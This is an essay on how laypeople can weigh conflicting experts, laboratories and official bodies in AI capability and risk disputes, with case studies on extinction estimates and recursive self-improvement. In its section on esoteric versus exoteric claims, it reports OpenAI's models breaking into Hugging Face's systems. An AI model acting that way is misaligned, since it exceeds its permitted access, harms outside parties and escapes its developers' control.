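# Conflicting Authorities on AI: How to Weigh Experts, Laboratories and Official Bodies in Disputes about Capabilities and Risks

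## What it means to settle a question by authority, and who the authorities on AI are

An appeal to authority is an argument that a claim is true, or probably true, because a particular person or body has asserted it. Such appeals are common in disputes about artificial intelligence (AI), where few people can examine the most capable systems or follow the research on them. An *authority* here is any person, organisation or official body whose word someone offers as a reason to believe a claim. These claims include capability claims, about what an AI system can do now or will be able to do by a stated date, and risk claims, about how likely a harm from AI is or how large it would be. Settling such a question by authority means accepting an answer because of who gives it, without working through the direct evidence (the observations and arguments that bear on the claim itself).

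On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. The next day he was backed by Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Hubinger wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, gives a "0% chance" that 2030 will be the end of the world. A column in the Financial Express reported this as "zero chance", alongside the opinions of two Nobel laureates, several chief executives and the president of the United States.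 Anyone arguing about AI can now quote Hubinger or Huang, and will probably meet someone who quotes the other.

People usually try to settle such disputes in one of four ways. The first is to cite the higher credential. Geoffrey Hinton has a Nobel Prize and, by the column's account, seemed to find a figure above 10% for the risk of extinction not unreasonable, while Huang runs the most valuable company in the world. The second is to cite the larger number of supporters. CBS News noted that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. The third is to cite an official body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests new models for the British government. The government's statement to CBS News gave no figure for the risk of extinction, so neither side can cite it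 as support. The fourth is to attack the rival's motives. Huang said that the people spreading such claims "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", and added that he did not know what their motives were (Hong, 2026, *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons*). *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that some cynics suspect the biggest AI companies of wanting regulation that keeps out new competitors. Others point out that Huang sells the chips the industry runs on.

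Both sides can make all four moves, which is a large part of why the moves so rarely end anything.

### Why people rely on experts at all

Nobody can ignore authorities and rely only on direct evidence. Modern science depends on a division of labour in which each person can check only a small part of what everyone uses, and the researchers inside an AI laboratory also depend on one another's word.

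Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) argues that a layperson who relies on an expert lacks the expert's reasons for the belief, so the reliance is, in Hardwig's word, blind. He did not conclude that such reliance is a mistake, and held that people can gain knowledge through it. In most fields, the alternative is to believe things on much thinner evidence than the expert has.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman thought "blind" was too strong. Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that a layperson who lacks an expert's reasons for a claim can still have reason to think that the expert has good ones. He imagines someone resting in a parked car with closed eyes while a voice nearby describes the make and colour of passing cars. It is reasonable to believe the voice until the listener looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The listener then has no reason to believe the speaker,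 despite having learned nothing new about the cars. Facts about a speaker can therefore strengthen or destroy the case for believing what the speaker says.

The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton developed this into a general account, in which an appeal to expert opinion is defeasible, meaning that it gives a reason to accept a claim for now but further information can cancel that reason. He proposed six critical questions for testing such an appeal. How credible is the person as an expert? Does the claim fall within their field? What did they actually assert, and does the claim follow from it? Are they honest and careful? Do other experts agree? What evidence supports the assertion? The appeal becomes a fallacy when someone uses it to shut out such questions, for instance by treating a famous name as the end of the discussion.

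It is hard to say that forecasting human extinction falls within either Hubinger's or Huang's field. Hubinger studies how AI systems go wrong, and Huang has built a company that designs chips. Both know things about AI that almost nobody else knows, but neither forecasts human extinction for a living, and it is doubtful that anyone has proven expertise in it.

### How much an expert's word is worth

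Calling an expert's word evidence leaves open how much evidence it is. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)

Suppose an outside evaluator announces that a new model can break into an ordinary company network without human help. Suppose also that this announcement is 90% likely if the claim is true and 30% likely if it is false, since the evaluator may mistake success on a practice network, which is easier to break into, for success on a real one. The announcement is then three times as likely if the claim is true (0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3), so it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 3. A reader who had given the claim a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, would now put the odds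 at 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. The reader's probability has more than doubled, but the claim is still more likely false than true.

A ratio below 1 counts against the claim. If a speaker would have said the same thing whether or not the claim was true, the ratio is exactly 1 and the statement changes nothing, however eminent the speaker.

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi argues that an expert's opinion is generally weak evidence for a claim. In *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments*, Mizrahi (2013) calls an argument weak if its premises, even when true, give the conclusion little or no support. On his account, an expert's opinion supports a claim only if it makes the claim significantly more likely to be true. He claims that research on expertise finds expert opinion only slightly more accurate than chance and much less accurate than decision procedures, which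 are fixed rules for turning data into a verdict. Suppose, for example, that an expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 55% of the time, whether the correct answer is yes or no. The likelihood ratio is 55 ÷ 45, or about 1.2, so the expert's answer moves a listener from 50% to 55%. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi (2018) added that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

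Seidel (2014), in *From Reasonably Scrutinizing Authorities To Scepticism*, rejected Mizrahi's conclusion and saw the argument as moving from reasonable doubt about particular authorities to distrust of all of them. Seidel and Walton disputed the studies on expert performance. David Botting, as Mizrahi recounts in a later reply, questioned the premise that reliability is a necessary condition. Hinton (2015), in *Mizrahi and Seidel*, thought the two men were partly arguing at cross-purposes because they meant different things by "expert" and "opinion".

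Hinton's diagnosis seems right, and it suggests how far the objection holds. Mizrahi targets judgement under uncertainty, where experts offer opinions on questions nobody can yet answer. Goldman's example, by contrast, is the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon. They had to choose a workable series of steps from indefinitely many, and guesswork would almost certainly have failed. An average over uncertain judgements is weak evidence of how reliable such people are. The likelihood ratio for an expert's opinion therefore depends on the expert and the kind of question.

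People can often check within days whether a model can do a certain task, and those who build and test models constantly learn from their failures. But no one gets such practice at predicting extinction within a decade. Expert judgement about it is close to the kind that Mizrahi distrusts, and his objection applies as much to Huang's 0% as to Hubinger's 10%.

### The two-expert problem

When two experts contradict each other, a layperson can't rely on a rule of trusting people by default, because nobody can believe both. Goldman's novice/2-expert problem (below, the two-expert problem) is whether a layperson can, without becoming an expert, have good grounds for trusting one of two rival experts more than the other.

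A physicist can assess another physicist by comparing the other's views with her own. Goldman's novice cannot do this because a layperson either has no views in the field or does not trust them enough to judge experts by them. The novice is like a juror who hears two witnesses disagree about a crime. The juror did not see it, but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good each one's eyesight is. Goldman asks whether similar checks exist for intellectual experts. He seeks only grounds to give one side *more* credence, which is a lower bar than accepting everything it says.

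Being an expert is different from being known as one. An expert in Goldman's objective sense has a substantial body of true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. A reputational expert is someone whom many people believe to be an expert, rightly or wrongly. Grundmann observes in *Experts* that reputation is neither necessary nor sufficient for expertise, since some geniuses go unrecognised and some charlatans have large followings. He also describes Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but can answer almost any mathematical question by asking a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. This does not make him a mathematician. Plenty of public commentary on AI comes from people in Max's position, who relay what a laboratory has told them. What they relay may well be true, but it is only as reliable as the laboratory's own statements.

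Goldman also allows for a weaker sense of "expert". Someone who knows all the evidence and published opinions in a field but is largely wrong about its main questions is an expert in this weak sense, though not in the strong one. When two well-read researchers hold opposite views on whether AI will kill everyone, they may both be experts in the weak sense. They cannot both be right, and a layperson cannot tell which of them is wrong just from knowing that both are well read.

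Goldman also divides experts' statements into *esoteric* and *exoteric* ones. Esoteric statements belong to the field of expertise, and a layperson can't tell whether they are true. Exoteric statements are ones a layperson can check, at once or later. A statement can be esoteric even if every word in it is familiar. Anyone can understand "AI could kill all humans", but almost no one can assess it. An esoteric statement can also become exoteric over time. In Goldman's example, only an astronomer can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens.

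This makes some statements about AI much more useful to laypeople than others. For years, laypeople could not check the claim that a future system could escape its developers' control and attack outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI publicly admitted it, so newspaper readers can now confirm that such a breach happened. They will be able to check Huang's statement about 2030 once that year is over. Hubinger's forecast of a little over 10% will be harder to check, because humanity's survival to 2036 would not prove it wrong and nobody would be left to check it if humanity had died out.

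Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a layperson might use to choose between rival experts:

- (A) the arguments that the rivals give for their own views and against each other's;
- (B) how many other experts agree with each side;
- (C) what third parties who can judge expertise think of each rival, including formal credentials;
- (D) the rivals' interests and biases;
- (E) their past track records.

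The four moves of September draw on only some of the sources in this list. Citing the larger number draws on (B), attacking a motive on (D), and citing credentials on (C). Citing an official body draws on (B) if the body is treated as one more expert, or on (C) if it is treated as a judge of the others. None of the moves draws on the arguments or the track records, though Goldman thinks track records may be the best source a layperson has.

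Listeners can learn more from experts' arguments than one might expect, even when they cannot check the premises. Goldman calls it *direct* justification when a listener accepts a conclusion because she can see that the premises are true and support it, which is seldom possible on esoteric subjects. He thinks *indirect* justification is sometimes possible. If one expert rebuts every piece of her opponent's evidence and the opponent never answers her rebuttals, the listener has some reason to suspect that she knows more, even without being able to judge any of the rebuttals. Goldman warns against reading much into speed and polish, which practised debaters and coached witnesses can show without knowing more. The quotations that circulated in September give a listener little evidence of this kind. Hubinger's post gave a number without showing how he reached it, and Huang called the warnings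 "not grounded in science" without answering the arguments for them.

### Who the authorities on AI are

Hubinger and Huang make a convenient pair, but the real dispute has many more voices. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing views and ideologies. The authorities whom people cite fall roughly into these kinds:

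- **Individual scientists and executives** speak for themselves, as Hinton and Hubinger do, or for a company, as Huang may.
- **Laboratories** such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable models and publish statements about what these can do.
- **Outside evaluators** such as METR test or investigate models that other organisations have built.
- **Official bodies** such as the UK's AI Security Institute do so for a government, or advise one.
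- **Survey and forecasting panels** put the same question to many researchers or practised forecasters and report the spread of their answers.

These kinds of authority overlap. A laboratory's researcher who posts a personal estimate is speaking as an individual, but headlines will still attach the laboratory's name to it. The Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* pointed out that Hubinger's figure was his own and that Anthropic had not adopted it.

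### The order of the steps

A layperson judging such a dispute does best to take the steps in a fixed order, because an early step can make the rest unnecessary. The first is to establish what each authority actually claimed, since some contradictions disappear once the dates and definitions are compared. The second is to ask whether a test can decide the matter, in which case reputations hardly count. If no test can, the layperson has to ask who is in a position to know the answer, and then how many independent sources there are, since people who merely repeat one another add nothing to the first of them. The next steps are to check each speaker's past judgements and then what each gains by speaking. The last step is to combine the results, using likelihood ratios where the numbers allow it, and decide whether they are strong enough to settle the question.

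## Establishing exactly what each authority claimed

Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers the decade to 2036, while Huang's 0% concerns only 2030. If the risk over the decade were exactly 10%, spread evenly across the years, only about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Someone could roughly accept Huang's answer for 2030 and still share most of Hubinger's worry about later years. They still disagree, because Huang rejects the warnings altogether. But the gap between them is smaller than the two figures suggest, and nobody can measure it until both men answer the same question.

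### Tracing a claim to its source

Most quotations about AI reach readers second- or third-hand, so the first task is to find the speaker's own statement in a post, paper, transcript, recording or technical document. The headline of Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) suggests that several scientists predicted extinction. Semafor quotes one of them, the safety researcher Paul Christiano, as seeing a "meaningful risk" that people will lose control of AI, disastrously and permanently, "in the very near term", and as warning that "most people could die". Neither statement is a prediction of extinction, because a loss of control might not kill everyone and the death of most people would still leave survivors.

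With the original in hand, a reader should write down its exact wording, its date, the time span it covers, any conditions, and the definitions of its main terms. It also helps to note whether the speaker represents an employer. Much of this record would be blank for Christiano's statement. He gave no probability, and "the very near term" could mean one year or five. His "meaningful risk" could be higher or lower than Hubinger's 10%, so it would be wrong to cite him as confirming that number.

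Sceptics' claims need to be reported just as exactly. Exame's *Como sobreviver ao apocalipse da IA?* (2026) reports the view of James Pethokoukis, of the American Enterprise Institute, that nobody has yet made a plausible case that an AI apocalypse is even possible. He also recommends isolating AI agents and being able to shut them down quickly. His reported view is a judgement about the arguments so far and gives no probability, so an opponent of regulation who quotes him as putting the risk at zero misrepresents him.

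If nobody can find the original, a quotation is only a lead and deserves little weight. Martins (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel e "pai" da IA*, an article of 26 November, quotes Hinton in the headline as saying that if human history were a day, we would probably be in its last second. The line sounds like a forecast but gives no date that anyone could check. If history means the roughly 300,000 years of our species, one second is about three and a half years. If it means 5,000 years of written records, one second is about three weeks. Hinton may also have meant only that AI arrived very late in human history.

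### Sorting the disagreement

Once the claims are written down, the reader can identify what kind of disagreement remains. People may differ about present facts (how much of a laboratory's code AI writes today), forecasts (what AI will do by 2028), causes (whether more automated researchers would speed up progress without more chips), definitions (what counts as self-improvement) or values (whether faster medical progress is worth a given risk). Data can settle a dispute about present facts, and most forecasts will prove right or wrong in time. Research can narrow a dispute about causes. A dispute about definitions requires restating the claims in shared terms. Expertise in AI doesn't give anyone special authority on values.

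These five types come from *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which first appeared in December 2025 and was revised in September 2026. The study covers the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. Large language models extracted what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then rebuilt the reasoning as chains, each consisting of a conclusion, the premises that support it and the links between them. DeepSeek and Claude did every task separately, and GPT-4.1 checked both results against the source and made the final decision. The models also supplied premises that a speaker needed but never stated, and 76% of the 1,943 conclusions depended on at least one of these. Two human reviewers checked 200 chains and had no reservations about 196 of them.

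The researchers next paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for premises on which the two speakers contradicted each other. They called a disagreement a root if it stood on its own, and derivative if resolving a root would make it disappear.

On existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements were about causes, 25.7% about forecasts and 19.0% about present facts. Statements of present fact made up 38.6% of the premises, so opponents disagreed about present facts about half as often as that share would predict. On jobs, 47.8% of the root disagreements were about forecasts, 37.8% about causes and only 7.5% about present facts. Koçak and colleagues conclude that opposing sides rarely divide over current facts. That fits the debate about jobs, but "rarely" seems too strong for existential risk, where almost one root disagreement in five was about present facts.

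One of their pairs is Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligent system permanently. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what the technology can do now. They disagree about whether new capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, which is a forecast. They also disagree about whether a world with many well-behaved AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure, which is a question about causes. Their third disagreement is over whether the long history of countermeasures against new technologies is any guide to failures that allow no second chance. A layperson who knows this can look for evidence on those three points instead of asking which man understands present-day AI better.

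Many supposed opponents did not contradict each other. Two conclusions counted as conflicting only if one person could not hold both. By that test, 82.0% of the optimist–pessimist pairs conflicted on existential risk, but only 36.9% did on jobs. An economist who expects new jobs to appear and another who expects painful losses along the way may both be right.

The study is limited to the guests of one podcast, language models did nearly all the sorting, and most of the paired speakers never had a chance to answer each other. It also describes only the reasons people give in public, without assessing whether any premise was true. But it cites an earlier project in which opposing experts spent months examining one another's reasons, and which also traced the dispute mainly to forecasts and causal beliefs. Because the two methods are so different, their agreement is some reason to trust the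 result.

### Hinton's figures

People attribute three estimates of the danger from AI to Geoffrey Hinton: over 50%, 10 to 20%, and about 10%. A reader who compares them might conclude that he keeps changing his mind, or might choose whichever one suits their argument.

The figure above 50% is his independent view, what he would believe from his own reasoning alone. A person who respects colleagues with lower estimates may move some way towards them, and so can consistently have a high independent estimate and a much lower overall one. Reports should never present the two side by side as if they were successive forecasts.

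The range of 10 to 20% usually refers to extinction within three decades. Puresource News, a little-known site, reported that Hinton gave it in that form at the Sana AI Summit in New York in late May or early June 2026. Exame printed the same range without a time span, as the chance that AI will be "humanity's last invention". The article's ten-year window belongs to a different claim, from a BBC interview, that AI could manipulate people into social chaos or help to develop biochemical weapons and computer viruses. A hurried reader could easily combine the two into a 10 to 20% risk of extinction within ten years, which would roughly triple the risk per year. In Fortune (2026), Hinton speaks of the next 20 years, but he is making a capability claim, about AI closing the gap with Albert Einstein, and gives no probability of disaster.

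In September 2026, Hinton seemed to find Hubinger's estimate of about 10% within a decade not unreasonable. That is a weaker claim than offering the number as his own estimate, since a person may find several different numbers reasonable.

Hinton's estimates of the risk of extinction, 10% over ten years and 10 to 20% over thirty years, can both be right only if most of the danger comes early. At a steady 10% per decade, the risk over thirty years would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, which is above his range. To keep the total at or below 20%, the chance of extinction in the second and third decades together, if humanity survived the first, could be at most 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or about 11%. The quotations don't show whether Hinton believes that the next decade is by far the most dangerous, has become more worried since he gave the longer-term range, or gave the figures without calculating whether they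 were consistent.

Hinton's thirty-year range can be compared with other people's estimates of extinction within thirty years. His independent view is a different kind of judgement from Hubinger's 10% and usually comes without a time span, so those two are not comparable. Averaging Hinton's three figures would not give the probability of any event.

### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

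This question sounds like one about present facts, and both sides can cite good sources. Yet "speeding up its own development" can mean at least five things, roughly in order of strength:

- AI does a large share of the work of building AI.
- Progress is faster than it would be without AI's help.
- AI's help has doubled the pace of progress, and the doubling has lasted.
- The feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more researchers or more computing power.
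- Progress accelerates so much that years of advances take months or less.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made claims of different strengths. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that within four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, which is a claim about the share of code. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better successors, "is starting to happen across the industry". But in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document published with the model that month, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. The company also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", and put the figure for August at 26%.

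Others have asked whether the process can sustain itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues judged that the feedback was not yet strong enough. In his essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (27 September 2026), the futurist Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but calculates that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The next day, 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They included Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

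Clark had already put the chance that an AI system will be able to create its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60%, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*. Hinton returned to the subject on 3 October in a post on X, which the Chinese journalist 董 describes in *AI教父"Hinton首篇RSI论文*.

| Source | Claim | Question it answers |
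|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" | Has the process begun? |
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | No sustained doubling of pace attributable to AI | Has AI's help passed a particular speed? |
| Anthropic's index, August 2026 | Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development | How much of the work does AI do? |
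| Cunningham and colleagues, July 2026 | The feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself | Can the process keep accelerating unaided? |
| Naam, September 2026 | AI already helps, but the loop would need to be 5–10 times stronger | How far is the process from sustaining itself? |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Gains are below the threshold for an explosion, but newer systems are probably approaching it | How far is the process from an explosion? |
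| Clark, in Hindustan Times, June 2026 | 60% chance of an AI able to build its successor alone by the end of 2028 | When will AI be able to do without people? |
| Hinton's post, in 董, October 2026 | Many leading researchers have only recently come to believe that an explosion may happen soon | What do researchers expect? |

None of these statements rules out any of the others. Anthropic's 26% is consistent with its finding that the pace of progress has not doubled, because 26% is AI's share of the work, not the gain in speed. If AI takes over 26% of the work and finishes it instantly, while people do the remaining 74% at their old pace, the whole job takes 74% as long, and progress is 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. In this simple model, AI would have to do half the work to double the pace. The true gain could be larger if AI does useful work that nobody would otherwise have done,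 or smaller if people spend much of their time correcting it.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" causes more trouble because people define it differently. Naam notes that people apply it even to AI making human researchers more productive. Hindustan Times reserves it for a closed loop, which begins only when an AI can build its successor without people. Amodei can say that it is starting in the loose sense, while Clark's 60% for the strict sense leaves a 40% chance that it will not be possible even by the end of 2028. A debater could present the two Anthropic founders as contradicting each other when they may just be using different definitions.

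The meaning of "singularity" has loosened in the same way. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defined it as the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution, and reported that leading developers think it has arrived. That definition requires only some acceleration, not an explosion, and Naam could probably accept that there is some acceleration while remaining just as sceptical.

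In the podcast study, definitions accounted for only about 4% of the root disagreements on existential risk. They matter much more in this dispute, perhaps because it concerns a process that has only just begun and has no settled vocabulary.

### The 22-author paper and its press accounts

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. They write that automating AI research *could* trigger one. They call the evidence preliminary, sometimes mixed and in some cases indirect, and say that productivity gains have not yet reached the necessary threshold. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years and think the possibility of full automation in that time deserves to be taken seriously.

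Two of their numbers were widely repeated. The first is mid-2028, by which time, according to "some tentative extrapolations", AI will have automated research projects that take people months. This is a date for that capability, not for an intelligence explosion. It is based on measurements by METR, the outside evaluator, of how long a task AI systems can complete, judged by the time a human expert would need. That length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. The extrapolation assumes that the faster trend continues.

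The second number is five weeks, the time in which AI might one day make as much progress as it now makes in a year. To reach it, Chan and colleagues treat the quality of AI software as a single quantity, *A*, which grows according to how much research labour, *E*, goes into it:

growth of *A* per unit of time = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here λ measures how much extra progress extra labour brings, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. The paper assumes that AI has fully automated the research, so better software means proportionally more or better automated researchers, and *E* rises in step with *A*. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, but if it is smaller, progress fades. The paper expresses this as a ratio, *r* = λ ÷ β, with the dividing line at *r* = 1.

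They take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's earlier analysis of historical data. Averaged over three subfields of AI, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before (½ to the power 0.39). If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what would have taken a year at the original pace takes about five weeks.

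The calculation therefore begins only after full automation, which, as the authors acknowledge, has not happened. They also disclose that it leaves out shortages of computing power and data, and that it assumes *r* stays at its historical level, which is itself uncertain. They report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for the three subfields, but two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1 (to 0.727 and 0.380), where progress would slow instead of exploding.

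The press accounts differ mostly in how many of these conditions they kept. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, wrote for Axios that the authors say self-improving models "will create" an intelligence explosion, but they wrote "could". Further down he reported that they consider it far from certain, so readers of the whole article got the right impression. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) correctly reported that the explosion had not begun. But it said that progress would reach tenfold speed in a year and a half if nothing held the process back, without explaining that this period starts at full automation, so a reader could easily take it to mean early 2028.

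董 presented the five weeks in the headline as a future possibility and stated the condition, full automation, in the text. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, kept the word "tentative" for the 2028 date and said that the authors wrote in a personal capacity, which matters to anyone tempted to cite the paper as the position of OpenAI or Anthropic. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio* was the most cautious account, noting that the authors neither call the scenario inevitable nor claim that it has already happened.

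Even a summary from an institution close to the work can leave out an important point. GovAI, a research organisation where the paper's first author works, wrote in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback loop could radically accelerate progress, overcoming obstacles such as diminishing returns. The summary kept "preliminary" and "could", but left out the paper's sentence stating that the threshold has not yet been reached. That sentence is the most useful one in the paper for someone trying to find out whether AI is already accelerating its own progress without limit.

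Older evidence about an "intelligence explosion" may not concern the same claim as the paper. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, cites a 2023 survey in which 53% of the machine learning researchers who responded thought an intelligence explosion at least 50% likely. The survey asked about a feedback loop that would make *technological* progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Chan and colleagues mean progress in AI, and they warn that even superhuman systems might not greatly accelerate technology in general, because experiments and supply chains take time. The survey asked a different question, and a survey's wording can change its answers considerably, so the 53% does not support the paper's forecast.

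### What they still disagree about

Naam and Chan and colleagues agree that AI helps to build AI and that the process cannot yet sustain itself. They disagree about how far it is from doing so and whether the feedback will ever become strong enough. If the strength of the loop doubled every year, it would close Naam's gap of a factor of five to ten in about two to three and a half years, and "approaching" would be a fair description. If diminishing returns held the loop near its present strength, it would never reach the threshold. Naam expects very rapid progress but no sudden explosion soon, and adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

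The disagreement over causes is about what would hold the process back. If testing new ideas takes proportionally more computing power as models grow, the limited data available suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues accept this, and call the evidence mixed on whether testing does take proportionally more. They are more confident that automated researchers could overcome diminishing returns, but acknowledge that the estimates come from years when computing power was growing fast. Some of the progress they attribute to better software may therefore have come from more chips, in which case the true *r* is lower than estimated.

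In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord argues that growth which reaches infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. He also identifies an intermediate kind of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time. Evidence against a runaway explosion is therefore not evidence that progress will stay steady.

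Researchers outside this exchange are divided too. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading laboratories. Those at the laboratories may know something the academics don't, or they may have absorbed their employers' expectations. A layperson cannot tell which from their exact wording.

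Naam asks for better data, as do Chan and colleagues. The most useful would be figures on how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and automated researchers, which would allow a better estimate of *r*. Most of those figures exist only inside the companies.

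## Checking whether a test can settle the question without the authorities

If AI companies published the figures that Naam and Chan and colleagues ask for, anyone able to follow the calculation could do it and see whether the loop sustains itself. Naam's and Chan's reputations would then hardly matter. So before comparing reputations, a layperson should find out whether an argument or a test can settle all or part of the dispute.

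### How an argument replaces its author

This step follows the reasoning in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a delinquent fourteen-year-old who each make a surprising claim about rocks and give no reasons. It is sensible to believe the geologist and doubt the boy. But if both then present full technical cases, equally good and with references that check out, the geologist's fame adds very little for a listener who can follow the cases.

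If one physicist gives a strong argument and another gives a weak one, their shared profession does not make their claims equally believable. Knowing a speaker's authority is no substitute for hearing the argument, although authority adds little once someone knows the whole argument.

Yudkowsky explains this with a chain of causes. When a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it, and experts who see the evidence come to believe the claim. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that evidence exists, and the sign loses its use once the listener has the evidence itself. He compares it to a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. Knowing only that it is night, one would give a 9% chance that the pavement is slippery. Knowing that the sprinkler is on, one would say 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing. In the language of probability theory, the sprinkler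 "screens off" the night. For an argument and its speaker, this becomes

P(claim | argument, speaker) ≈ P(claim | argument)

where the bar means "given".

The formula also helps readers avoid counting the same evidence twice. In the earlier example, an evaluator's announcement that a model could break into company networks multiplied the odds by 3, raising them from 1:4 to 3:4. Suppose the evaluator now publishes complete recordings of its tests, and that such recordings are nine times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. A reader who understands them should multiply the original odds by 9, which gives 9:4, or about 69%. Also multiplying by 3 for the announcement would give about 87%, which is too high because the announcement was based on the same tests.

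Yudkowsky writes the formula with an equals sign for the ideal case, which he admits nobody reaches in practice. A better authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and some steps depend on a feel for the subject that takes decades to acquire. He would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from E. T. Jaynes, a leading theorist of the subject, than to the same statement from himself. But he had found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and on that point the algebra outweighed Jaynes's authority.

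The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that only a few fields present full technical arguments to people able to understand them, and that even then the published argument is often a small part of what convinced its author. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people generally rely too much on authority when they could partly judge the arguments themselves. He made an exception for global warming, where so many observations are relevant that a layperson who tries to check them all will do worse than one who tries to choose the right authority.

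### What a layperson can check

The risk of extinction from AI looks more like global warming than like a geological claim with references that a reader can check. The arguments draw on computer science, economics and guesses about how institutions will behave, and a listener who follows nine steps out of ten may miss the flaw in the tenth. She can easily mistake finding the argument fluent for understanding it. The argument has not removed her need for authority, because she is still taking someone's word for the part she could not judge.

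Goldman's five sources of evidence were meant for people in this position. The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) that they cannot do what Goldman wants. He accepts that they are the right things to look at and that people do look at them, but he argues that using them well in a stubborn dispute takes the expertise that laypeople lack. To weigh a majority, for example, they must know whether its members reached their views independently. Scientists properly rely on one another all the time, and only insiders can tell how much reliance is healthy in their field. Levy shares Goldman's distrust of polished debating, and adds that both sides in a lasting dispute can usually produce good credentials.

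Levy compares the layperson who rules on such matters to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert in one field who passes judgement on another. He reasons that if experts are unreliable outside their own field, novices cannot be reliable there either. In his view, people use credentials and track records to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust the people those universities endorse, while someone who distrusts them will check credentials just as carefully, but from institutions they do trust.

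Levy advises individuals to "trust well", which he admits may not be very useful. He does not conclude that they should stop listening to experts or judge the science themselves. His practical proposal is for society to change the conditions in which people decide whom to trust, so that signs of trustworthiness better match reliability. More reliable news sources would reach more people, genuine experts would be easier to notice than charlatans, and widely trusted institutions would endorse well-tested claims. His model is the growth of large, anonymous markets, where trade associations, stock exchanges and government rules partly replaced buyers' personal knowledge of sellers. He warns that any such scheme could give governments or companies too much power.

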